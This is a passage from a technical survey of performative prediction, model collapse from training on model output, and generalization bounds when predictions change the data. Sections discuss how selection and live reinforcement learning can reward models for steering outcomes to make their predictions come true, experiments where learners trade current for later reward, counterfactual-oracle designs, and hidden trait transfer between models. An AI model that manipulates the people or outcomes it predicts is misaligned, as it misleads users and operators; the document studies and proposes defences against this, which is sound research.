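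The proof uses online algorithms that stay calibrated against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One of them, K29, checks each candidate forecast p against its past errors. It adds up the differences between past outcomes and forecasts, giving more weight to cases with similar features and forecasts close to p. A positive sum means such forecasts have been too low. The algorithm picks a p at which the sum is zero, or 0 or 1 if there is no such p. The next outcome then cannot reinforce an existing bias, so the total bias grows only in proportion to √T.

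The final predictor uses one of the algorithm's past rules, picked at random, for each case. Perdomo measures bias with a set of tests, each of which averages the errors using its own weights between −1 and 1. For a million cases and 100 tests that vary continuously with the forecast, the bias is at most 0.021 on every test, with 95% confidence.

For yes-or-no events and squared error, a predictor that passes suitable tests is also performatively stable, but it can be the worst choice available. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast matches the resulting probability. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number barely above it is right on average, because the event happens 51% of the time after the first and 49% after the second. Judged by its own data, this calibrated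 forecaster appears to have no influence. Yet its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast can produce. A forecast of 0 would have an average error of only 0.01, since the event would then happen 1% of the time.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Scoring rules are another way to encourage honesty. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules assumes the forecast does not affect the event, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Squared error is proper under that assumption, but in the first example it rewards a forecast of 0 for an event that happens 20% of the time. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that proper rules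 can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem.

For yes-or-no events, a proper rule can come as close to honesty as its designer likes, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove this, and also that it is impossible with more than two outcomes. In the first example, one rule that works gives a forecast p the score

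e^(kp)·(1 + k(y − p)),

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. With k = 40, the best forecast is 0.35, and the event then has a probability of 0.34. But the penalty for forecasting 100% and being wrong is more than a hundred billion times the highest score available at 0.35, so nobody could use this rule to pay a forecaster.

### How far a platform can steer

A forecaster that nobody listens to cannot steer. Performative power measures how much influence a platform has:

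P = sup over f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is person u's data under the current algorithm, z_f(u) is that person's data if the platform took action f, and dist measures the difference between the two. P is the largest average change in people's data that the platform could cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under regularity conditions, a platform that only fits current data does worse than the performative optimum by at most a constant times P, so it would gain nothing from steering people if P were zero.

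The effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P, so an outsider can measure such a bound by experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this for online search with a browser extension that 85 people installed. For each Google or Bing search, the extension randomly chose to leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. It made the change in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared, and showed the same arrangement if the participant repeated the search. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625. Almost 99% were on Google.

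Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%, a relative loss of 44%. When moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. In searches where Google showed a shopping box, the box, advertisements and a one-place demotion together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%, but such searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, the clicks would therefore support almost any order it had chosen, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings as close to performatively stable. Google's order was still better in one respect, because its first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did there.

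The experiment is relevant to an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% figure to estimate how much of a rival's traffic Google could redirect. They assume that 80% of the rival's search visitors come from Google, that 70% of those come while the rival is among the top two results, and that a demotion reduces clicks by 80% of the measured effect. This gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%. The estimate depends on these assumptions and on the small set of searches with shopping boxes. The researchers recruited the participants personally, and the experiment measured only immediate reactions. After a permanent change, users might learn to look further down the page.

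### Does ordinary training reward steering?

A platform's ability to steer does not mean that its learning program will discover steering. In the forecasting example, let q(θ) be the event's probability. The slope of the performative risk is

2(θ − q(θ)) + q′(θ)·(1 − 2θ).

The first part is the effect of changing the forecast while the outcomes stay the same, and the second is the effect of changing the outcomes. Ordinary gradient training treats recorded outcomes as given, so it calculates only the first part. It stops at 1/3, where the first part is zero, even though the second part is 0.133 and a lower forecast would reduce the risk.

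If the learner trains on old records and nobody sees its outputs until training ends, those outputs cannot change the outcomes, so the second part is zero as well. This is the main argument that supervised learning does not reward a model for making its own predictions come true. The argument does not guarantee how the finished model will behave in new situations.

It also fails if someone selects models by their results in use. Suppose a company gives several forecasters to separate groups of users and keeps the one with the lowest error. A forecaster that always answers 0 will beat one that answers 1/3, even though nobody intended to reward steering. Live reinforcement learning has the same problem. When Cursor rewards its Tab model for accepted suggestions, the reward reflects any influence a suggestion had on the programmer's decision to accept it.

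Krueger and colleagues tested this difference between learning methods with two simple tasks. In the first, the learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around 0, so the best answer to both is 0. But if its second answer is above 0.5, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by adding at least 0.25 to its current error. In the second task, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next by 1. The researchers set the learner to maximise only the current reward, so they intended it to defect.

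Standard training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now sacrificed current performance for later gains, especially when the population was large and replacement was frequent. The loss and the rewards had not changed, but selection had favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier choices.

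Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed the game in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that mostly repeats its previous action usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so cooperation looks better than it is in the current round.

The researchers also simulated a news site where showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article visited less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. When the two recommenders were equally accurate, the one with population-based training changed users more than the ordinary one only if accuracy was above 60%. All these are toy environments that the researchers designed to allow steering.

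Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from its steering. In the two simple tasks, this reduced unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen with standard training, though learners in one setting still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

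Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a stricter separation in 2017, for AI systems that only answer questions. Before each answer, a random draw decides whether anyone will read it. The training program later scores only the unread answers against what happened, so no answer can improve its own score by changing the outcome. Christiano's random checks lack this protection because they come after people have used the answers.

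The main objection is that the system learns to predict a world in which it stays silent. Suppose that in the forecasting example, silence has the same effect as a forecast of 0, so the event happens 20% of the time. The system learns to answer 20%. When people read that answer, the probability rises to 28%. More training cannot correct the error, because the program never scores an answer that someone has read. The error would be larger for a system that forecasts share prices and whose readers trade on its forecasts.

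The method also withholds some answers from the people who asked for them. If the draw hides one answer in twenty, the system trains on only 5% of its questions. Hiding more answers speeds up training but makes the system less useful.

Finally, the protection covers only the answer that is scored. If many copies of one model answer related questions, one copy's answer, once read, can change the outcome used to score another copy. Two hidden forecasts of a share price would both score better if a third, published forecast made the price easier to predict. To rule this out, the operator would have to hide all the related answers together, and then nobody could use any of them.

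## What happens when models train on model output?

A generative model can change its future training data even if nobody reacts to what it produces. A language model learns to predict the next token and generates text by sampling from its predictions. If people post that text online and a company later collects it, the next model trains partly on its predecessor's predictions. Generated images and unchecked machine-made labels enter training sets in the same way. In the terms of performative prediction, the distribution D(θ) contains samples from θ. Researchers call the resulting damage model collapse, although they disagree about what counts as collapse.

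### Refitting a model to its own samples

A normal distribution is a very simple generative model, with only a mean and a variance. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. It then replaces the numbers with 100 new ones drawn from the fitted distribution, repeats the fit, and continues in this way.

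1. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the 100 numbers from their own mean.
2. No other point has a lower average squared distance from those numbers, so the result is lower than it would be if measured from the true mean. In expectation, it is (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 times the true variance.
3. Each round starts from the last fitted distribution, so the factors multiply. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

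Most runs keep less variance than this average, because a few high-variance runs raise it. In about half of the runs, less than 13% of the variance is left.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but the variance still shrinks in a typical run. Each round now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. After 100 rounds, the typical variance is about 36% of its starting value. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with this correction.

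Words and other separate items disappear more abruptly. If one in every 1,000 words is a particular word, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that copies the sample's frequencies will then never produce that word again. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each new model is trained this way on the previous one's output, only one item must eventually remain, and each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

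Total collapse may be very far off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the expected number of rounds before it happens grows with the size of the sample. They conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing its onset, assuming there are about a quadrillion tokens of public text. But rare items are at risk much sooner. A word that occurs once in the data has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round, however large the dataset.

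### Why keeping the old data bounds the error

Now suppose the program keeps every batch. For simplicity, assume it estimates only the mean and the numbers always have variance σ². The average of batch t is then the previous estimate Yₜ₋₁ plus a random error eₜ with variance σ²/100.

If the program replaces its data, the new estimate is just the average of the latest batch:

Yₜ = Yₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

The errors add up, so the variance of the estimate after t rounds is t·σ²/100. If the program accumulates data, the t − 1 old batches have an average of Yₜ₋₁, and the new estimate is

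Yₜ = [(t − 1)·Yₜ₋₁ + Yₜ₋₁ + eₜ] / t = Yₜ₋₁ + eₜ/t.

Each new error now counts only 1/t as much, and its variance 1/t² as much. The variance of the estimate is therefore

(σ²/100)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).

This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms it has. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved the corresponding bound for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. Dey and Donoho (2024) extended it to a large family of statistical models in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*.

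The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Data used for training | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic batch | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Only new synthetic data, with t times as many numbers in round t | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| The first real batch and all synthetic batches since | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
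| Only the first real batch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A new real batch every round, all kept | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Accumulation limits the damage, but the synthetic data add nothing useful here. After 1,000 rounds, the program's estimate from 100,000 numbers is worse than an estimate from only the 100 real numbers among them. In the second row, a larger synthetic dataset slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. If round t used t² times as many numbers as the first round, the error would again stay below 1.645 times the first model's, but round 100 would need a million numbers.

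### The experiments of 2024

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote the next 64 tokens for every 64-token passage, and the next generation trained on these continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced it from 115 to 34.

Later generations of models that trained only on generated text predicted real text less well. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Over the generations, the first model assigned a high probability to a larger share of the generated text, but the text also had a longer tail of passages that the first model would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which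 its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the effects of replacing and accumulating data in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they first trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a dataset as large as the original, and they trained a new model from scratch on either that dataset alone or all the data so far. Replacing the data raised the error on held-out stories for every model, while accumulating data kept the error steady or lowered it.

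Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the difference. To check, the researchers trained a third group of models on purely synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones. These models still got worse, but more slowly, which is consistent with the table's second row.

The results for images were less reassuring. When generated images replaced the earlier training data each round, a model trained on photographs of faces eventually produced essentially one face. When generated images accumulated alongside the earlier data, the model's error still rose, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. The error of a model of molecular shapes stayed roughly level over eight rounds of accumulation.

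Despite their contrasting titles, both studies found that replacing all the real data with model output does harm, and that keeping the real data prevents most of it. They disagree mainly about which design resembles the future web. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is unrealistic, because existing data stays on the internet after a model is trained.

The two studies also generated text differently. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled at random, and found that error rose faster under replacement when they made the sampling less random. Beam search may therefore have contributed to the loss of rare text that Shumailov and colleagues observed.

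A company may be unable to afford to train on all the data it has collected. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested a design in which data accumulate but each generation of model trains on a fixed-size subset. Performance declined slowly rather than collapsing.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers on the subject. Some require the risk to rise sharply or grow without limit, while another requires only that it increase. Others refer to shrinking variance, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of things that never occur in real data.

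How researchers define collapse can reverse their conclusion. Alemohammad and colleagues ran an experiment in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Even for a normal distribution, whether the error grows without limit depends on a minor choice of variance estimator, although the variance vanishes either way. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with the corrected estimate, the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the drifting mean, not the vanishing tails. With 100 numbers per round, the mean's expected squared drift increases by σ²/100 every round. If the program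 divides by 100 instead of 99 when estimating the variance, these increases shrink along with the variance, and their total never exceeds σ².

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if larger training sets stop improving it. They find that one synthetic example per 1,000 can be enough to cause collapse. By that standard, accumulation without new real data also leads to collapse, because the error stays near 1.64 times the first model's even as the dataset grows.

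### When human data keep arriving

People keep writing, so new data usually mix human and model output, and a learner often can't tell which items a model produced. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. If a share s of each new batch is synthetic and the learner estimates a mean by averaging all its data, the variance of the estimate after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/t when s is at most one half, as it would with purely human data. When s is above one half, the variance falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t^(2(1−s)). At s = 0.9, halving the variance takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for purely human data.

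In classification, empirical risk minimisation can stop improving. Suppose cases lie at three points on a line. The left point is negative, the right one is positive, and the learner has to find out whether the middle one is negative or positive. Each batch has n cases, and each case has a 1/n chance of being at the middle point.

1. There is roughly a 37% chance that the first batch contains no middle cases. The learner then has to guess their label, and may guess wrong.
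2. In later batches, each middle case carries the model's wrong label with probability s and the correct human label with probability 1 − s.
3. Empirical risk minimisation chooses whichever label is more common among the middle cases, so the model stays wrong while wrong labels are ahead.
4. Each new middle case increases the lead of the wrong labels by one with probability s and reduces it by one otherwise. If s is above one half, the chance that wrong labels lead from the first middle case onwards, forever, is 2s − 1.

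With s = 0.75, that chance is 50%. The mistake affects only one case in n, but no amount of further data is certain to correct it.

Amin and colleagues give two algorithms whose error goes to zero as long as s, the share of labels that are synthetic, is below 1. The first occasionally deploys a classifier that labels at random, then trains only on the data from the rounds that follow. The synthetic labels in those data are coin flips, so the correct label is still in the majority. With s = 0.75, for example, it appears 62.5% of the time. This is a form of exploration, and it means that users sometimes get a useless classifier.

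The second algorithm compares each label with the deployed model's own prediction. A label that differs must have come from a human, so it reveals a mistake by the model. The algorithm learns from these cases where the model is wrong and corrects it there. Its error falls roughly in proportion to 1/t^(1/2), compared with 1/t^(1/4) for the first algorithm. But the proof assumes that humans never mislabel anything and that all synthetic labels come from one known model, which is not true of the web.

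Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove a more general guarantee for generative models. Suppose a training method's error on n clean cases falls at least as fast as 1/n^p, and r is the human share of each new batch. If all earlier data are kept, the error after t rounds falls at least as fast as 1/t^min(p, r), apart from a logarithmic factor when p = r. For p = 1/2, the guaranteed rate is the same as with clean data if the human share is above one half. With a human share of 10%, the number of rounds must grow about 1,000-fold to halve the error bound.

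This guarantee is consistent with the failure of empirical risk minimisation because Wang and colleagues assume a method that can learn any mixture of human and synthetic data in its proper proportions. A classifier, by contrast, has to choose one label for each kind of case. If a narrow majority of those cases have a label, the classifier gives it to all of them, and training on its output then reinforces that majority. The guarantee also concerns only the distribution that the human data come from, so if those data have a constant bias, the model converges to the biased distribution.

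When many models train on each other's output, whether a model collapses depends on which models learn from which. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these relationships as a network, and defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A student that learns from a fixed teacher avoids runaway error because its teacher doesn't change. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does any model that keeps learning from it, even one that also has a stable source.

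### How long the first model's influence lasts

Hardt applies his theory of stable signals to this loop, with human text as the signal. Let P* be the distribution of human text and Pₜ that of the current model. If each new training set is a mixture with a fresh human share of aₜ, and the rest comes from the latest model, then retraining on unlimited data gives

Pₜ₊₁ = aₜP* + (1 − aₜ)Pₜ,

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = (1 − aₜ)·(Pₜ − P*).

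Each round therefore multiplies the model's difference from human text by 1 − aₜ. With 10% fresh text in every round, about a tenth of the first model's error remains after 22 rounds.

The error still goes to zero if the share of fresh data shrinks towards zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining fraction of the first model's error is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the error never falls below half of the first model's.

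Keeping all past output protects against new sampling errors, but it slows this correction, so old errors last longer. If every round adds the same amounts of human and generated text to a growing pool, the error remaining after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/t^r, where r is the human share of the added text. With r = 0.1 and an initial pool the size of one round's additions, about half of the first model's error remains after 1,000 rounds.

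Hardt's equations leave out sampling error. With no fresh text, they predict that the model never changes, whereas the normal distribution loses its variance because each round has only 100 numbers. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) includes the new errors from each round of training diffusion models, a common type of image generator. With a fresh share a, the contribution of an error made m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − a)^(2m), which leaves about 12% of it after ten rounds for a = 0.1. If every round adds a new error of at least some minimum size, the model never fully matches the real distribution.

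These results also qualify the claim in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible. In Hardt's model, recovery is impossible only if too little fresh data arrives. Rare cases that a model has lost can return if people still produce them and the company collects them.

### What selection and checking change

The theories above treat model output as an unfiltered sample. Such a sample contains no information about the world beyond what the model already contains, but a person or program that checks it can add some. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 93%, are right. If the next model is 93% accurate and the same checker filters its answers, 99% of the accepted answers will be right.

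This works only for errors the checker can detect. Suppose 5% of the first model's answers are wrong in a way the checker always misses. These answers make up 8% of the accepted answers after one round and 9.3% after two, because the checker never rejects them but does reject some right answers. Composer's broken tool calls spread in a similar way because Cursor's training never penalised them.

Keeping only typical examples can reduce variety much faster than sampling error does. If a program keeps only the half of its numbers closest to the mean, a normal distribution loses 86% of its variance in one round, even with unlimited data, and about 2% of the original variance remains after two. A filter that selects fluent, familiar-looking text could therefore improve a dataset's average quality while removing the rare cases a model most needs.

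When developers train on synthetic data deliberately, the information usually comes from a different source than in the collapse experiments. In knowledge distillation, for example, a small model can learn from a stronger one. TinyStories was made this way, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 writing all of its stories, and models with fewer than 10 million parameters can write simple, coherent English after training on it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories as the "real" data in their experiment, so their data were synthetic from the start, and the harm came from repeatedly replacing them.

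Another approach has a model rewrite human-written documents, so that the facts still come from people. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents a framework for generating synthetic data and cites both work on rephrasing web pages for training and a guide to generating trillions of tokens.

A teacher model can pass on traits that filtering its data by content would miss. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which a model with a preference for owls generated data unrelated to owls, and a student model trained on those data acquired the preference. This did not happen when teacher and student came from different base models.

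### What real training data contain

Developers have enlarged their training sets instead of replacing them. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Gerstgrasser and colleagues presume that the text collected from the internet for such models included both human and machine writing, but do not measure the proportions.

Evidence of model output in the sources of training data is easier to find. Wang and colleagues cite reports of AI-generated text on Wikipedia and in scientific writing. Wu and colleagues cite studies that found synthetic data in benchmarks and in supposedly human annotations collected by crowdsourcing, which splits a job into small tasks for many people online. A developer who buys human labels as a safeguard may therefore still get some that came from a model. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate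 that ChatGPT produced about a thousandth as many words a day as all of humanity. That figure is weak evidence about training data because it doesn't measure how much of the output people published.

Developers can try to filter out generated text to limit its share of the training data. Some researchers propose watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify generated text, but these help only with text from models that use them. Companies can also keep collections from before generated text was common, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already have such data. An old collection preserves rare words and styles but contains nothing about later events, so developers still need a reliable source of new human data.

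Schaeffer and colleagues predict that accumulating synthetic data alongside real data will not cause a catastrophic rise in risk. They expect some rare cases to be lost, but consider it unclear how many and how quickly. Average test loss could easily fail to show this. For example, if a model's loss doubles on one case in 1,000 and falls by 1% on the rest, its average loss falls.

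## Do guarantees from a finite sample survive feedback?

The textbook bound on the gap between training loss and risk assumes that the model has not influenced the sample and that the population will not react to the model. Theories of retraining allow the population to react, but the standard convergence theorem, as Kehrenberg and colleagues restate it, concerns the risk on the entire distribution that each deployment produces. In practice, an operator sees only a sample, often of people who have already reacted to an earlier model, and wants to know how the model will do on everyone else.

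### Who reacts to the predictions

Rodemann and colleagues use the example of a company that tests a new routing model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The test users are the sample, and all Bay Area users are the population. The company wants to bound the model's excess risk, the amount by which its risk exceeds that of the best candidate model. The distribution used to measure this risk depends on which users react to the model.

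If only the test users see the forecasts, their reactions distort the training data, but the population keeps its original distribution D₀. The excess risk of a model θ is then

Risk(θ, D₀) − min over φ of Risk(φ, D₀).

If the company releases θ to everyone, the population moves to a new distribution D₁, and the excess risk becomes

Risk(θ, D₁) − min over φ of Risk(φ, D₁).

This second definition applies whether or not the test users also reacted. If they did, the company also has the problem that it trained on altered records. Like ordinary regret, the definition measures every alternative φ on data that θ produced. A performatively stable model therefore has no excess risk, even if another model would have led to better data.

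The company may also keep retraining on the whole population after the release. Rodemann and colleagues bound the total excess risk over all these rounds, but their bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even when retraining converges and the later models have almost no excess risk.

### When the sample confirms and the population negates

Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of people, and 10% of all people then react to its predictions. In the sample, those who react might all be people the model was wrong about, and their reactions might make its predictions come true, which would lower the error rate to 10%. In the population, those who react might all be people the model was right about, and they might do the opposite of what it predicted, which would raise the error rate to 30%. The two error rates would then differ by 20 percentage points, twice the share who reacted, and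 more data would not reduce the gap.

Rodemann and colleagues call this worst-case combination an "empirical echo chamber". Exactly opposite reactions are unlikely if the sample is drawn at random from the population, but a milder version is realistic for traffic. A few hundred test users can all follow a forecast of light traffic without congesting the road, but the same forecast may cause a jam when every driver has the app.

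For error rates, a simple count extends the textbook guarantee to this situation. Each altered case changes the sample's error rate by at most 1/n. If m of the n sampled cases and a share s of the population have changed, the gap between the population's error rate and the sample's is at most

textbook margin + m/n + s.

With 1,000 models fixed in advance, 10,000 cases and 3% reacting in each group, the bound is 0.023 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.083. It holds even for a model fitted to the altered sample, because the textbook margin of 0.023 covers all 1,000 models at once.

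### The bound term by term

Rodemann and colleagues prove a more general bound for smooth, strongly convex losses and populations that may react gradually. It covers a company that retrains T times on the same n people and then releases the model to everyone. Let L be the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and let Δ be the largest possible distance between two data points. The number p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. It is 1 for the earth mover's distance, and higher orders give more weight to long moves. The excess risk is at most the sum of four terms:

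1. *Distance between the original sample and the population.* This term is proportional to L·(1/n)^(1/ν), where ν is the number of dimensions of the data. Halving it takes 16 times as many cases in four dimensions and about 268 million times as many in 28.
2. *Richness of the set of models.* This term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in many textbook bounds.
3. *Alteration of the sample.* This term is L·(β/γ)·Δ·(1 + r + … + r^(T−1))·(m/n)^(1/p), where m is the largest number of sampled people who react in any round and r = ε(1 + β/γ).
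4. *Reaction of the population.* This term is proportional to s̄^(1/p), where s̄ is an upper estimate of the share of the population that will react.

In the third term, the first round moves at most m cases, each by at most Δ. Every later round moves the sample at most r times as far as the round before, because both the data and the model have changed. The sum stays bounded if r is below 1, grows linearly with the number of rounds if r is 1, and exponentially if r is above 1. Brown and colleagues required the same quantity r to be below 1 for retraining to converge in a population with memory.

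The company can count n, T and m, and it can calculate L, β and γ because it chose the loss and the set of models. It cannot observe the sensitivity ε, but ε matters only from the second round on. For the population's reaction, it can use the sample's response rate plus a margin:

s̄ = m/n + q·√((m/n)(1 − m/n)/n),

where q is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. If 300 of 10,000 test users change their routes, s̄ is 3.3%. This estimate assumes that the test users are a random sample, which San Francisco drivers are not. It also assumes that people react in the same way however many others have the app.

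### Changing people and learning about them

The first two terms vanish as the sample grows, but the other two vanish only if the share of people who react also goes to zero. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. A job centre that sends more people to training helps more of them but also alters more of the records it learns from.

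The trade-off applies to guarantees that assume very little about how people react. With stronger assumptions, an operator can learn from interventions, such as randomising some of its predictions.

Rodemann and colleagues also conclude that the initial model, fitted before anyone reacted, has the lowest bound, because each round of retraining adds to the sum in the third term. They add that the altered samples are still useful for estimating how many people will react. If 300, 200 and 100 of 10,000 test users react in three successive rounds, using the highest count gives an upper estimate of 3.3% for the population, while pooling all three rounds gives 2.1%.

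Both conclusions are uncertain. Pooling treats the rounds as independent measurements of one response rate, although the same people took part each time. The population in this example has never seen the model, so the 3% response rate from the first round may be a better guide than the average across rounds.

The initial model also may not have the lowest risk. In the earlier lending example, the model fitted before any feedback has θ = 0.2, but releasing it moves the best value to 0.24, so its excess squared error is 0.0016. If people in the sample react as the population will, retraining once gives θ = 0.24. Releasing that model moves the best value to 0.248, so its excess squared error is 0.000064. The initial model is the safer choice only when the sample's reactions may be misleading.

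### German job seekers

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with German unemployment records. Many employment services predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and offer training to those at high risk. If the training works, it makes the predictions wrong. The data are a 2% sample of the country's labour market records from 1975 to 2017, with more than 60 million rows before processing.

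For the first illustration, the researchers used data on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and compressed 28 features into four. Within 14 days, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 people (3.0%). The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a logistic regression's predictions. The records contain no actual predictions, so the changes may have had other causes.

They report with 95% confidence that the retrained model's risk on the original population is at most 0.3 higher than its average loss on the altered sample. For comparison, always predicting 50% gives a logistic loss of 0.69.

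However, the paper's own constants give a much weaker guarantee. The relevant part of the bound for this gap is the third term without the factor β/γ. With L = Δ = √5, p = 2 and r = 0.09, that term is 5 × 1.09 × √0.0302, or about 0.95, but the paper gives 0.29. The sampling term should contain a fourth root because the data have four dimensions by the paper's count, but the calculation uses a square root. Correcting this raises the term from 0.02 to 0.20. The total is then about 1.15, which is too loose to be useful because always predicting 50% guarantees a loss of only 0.69.

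Much of this looseness comes from choosing p = 2, which turns a response rate of 3% into a factor of 0.17. The theorem also allows p = 1, which would reduce the 0.95 to about 0.16.

The second illustration simulates the training programme. The researchers ranked 41,585 job seekers by predicted risk and assigned between 1% and 50% of them to training. They assumed that everyone who got training found a job. The bound rises with the share trained because the main term in its formula is 56 times the square root of that share, which is 5.6 when 1% get training and about 40 when half do. With the model's parameters limited as in the paper, no single prediction can have a loss above about 5.3, so the bound excludes no possible loss. Rodemann and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration, not an application. It shows how the guarantee depends on the response rate but provides no evidence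 of how well such models generalise in practice.

### Learners that label their own data

Rodemann and Bailie ask a related question about programs that alter their own training samples while the population stays the same. In self-training, for example, a program fits a model to labelled cases, uses it to label new ones, adds those with the most confident predictions to the sample, and refits. Nobody checks the added labels, so the training error can fall simply because the model is scored against labels it produced.

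The bound assumes that the original n cases are i.i.d. but assumes nothing about the quality of the added ones. Instead, it requires the algorithm to use a smooth loss and to respond to a small change in the model or the sample with only a small change in the next sample. An operator can check these conditions, but common programs violate them. For example, a program that always adds the single case it is most confident about fails because a tiny change in the model can change which case that is. To meet the conditions, a program has to select cases more gradually and label them with probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. The bound does not require strong convexity, so it can apply to neural networks.

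In the paper's example, a model predicts pipeline failures from age and pressure. It starts with 10,000 labelled pipelines and changes one case per round. With 95% confidence, its risk exceeds its training loss after T rounds by at most

0.163 + √6·(1 − 0.9999^T).

The first part covers the distance between the original sample and the population, and the second covers the distortion from self-labelling. After 100 rounds the limit is 0.187. To keep the limit below 0.2, an operator has to stop after 153 rounds.

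The operator can check the bound after every round without losing confidence in it, because the only chance event in the guarantee is the draw of the original sample. If that sample is close enough to the population, the bound holds for every T at once. The number 153 is less reliable because the constants behind the first part are only examples. If one of them were four times less favourable, that part alone would be 0.26, and the operator could not add any cases.

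Every added label raises the limit, even a correct one. The rule therefore protects against bad labels but is too conservative for an active learner with reliable annotators. Rodemann and Bailie acknowledge that their bounds are not tight in that case.

### Confidence intervals for a retrained model

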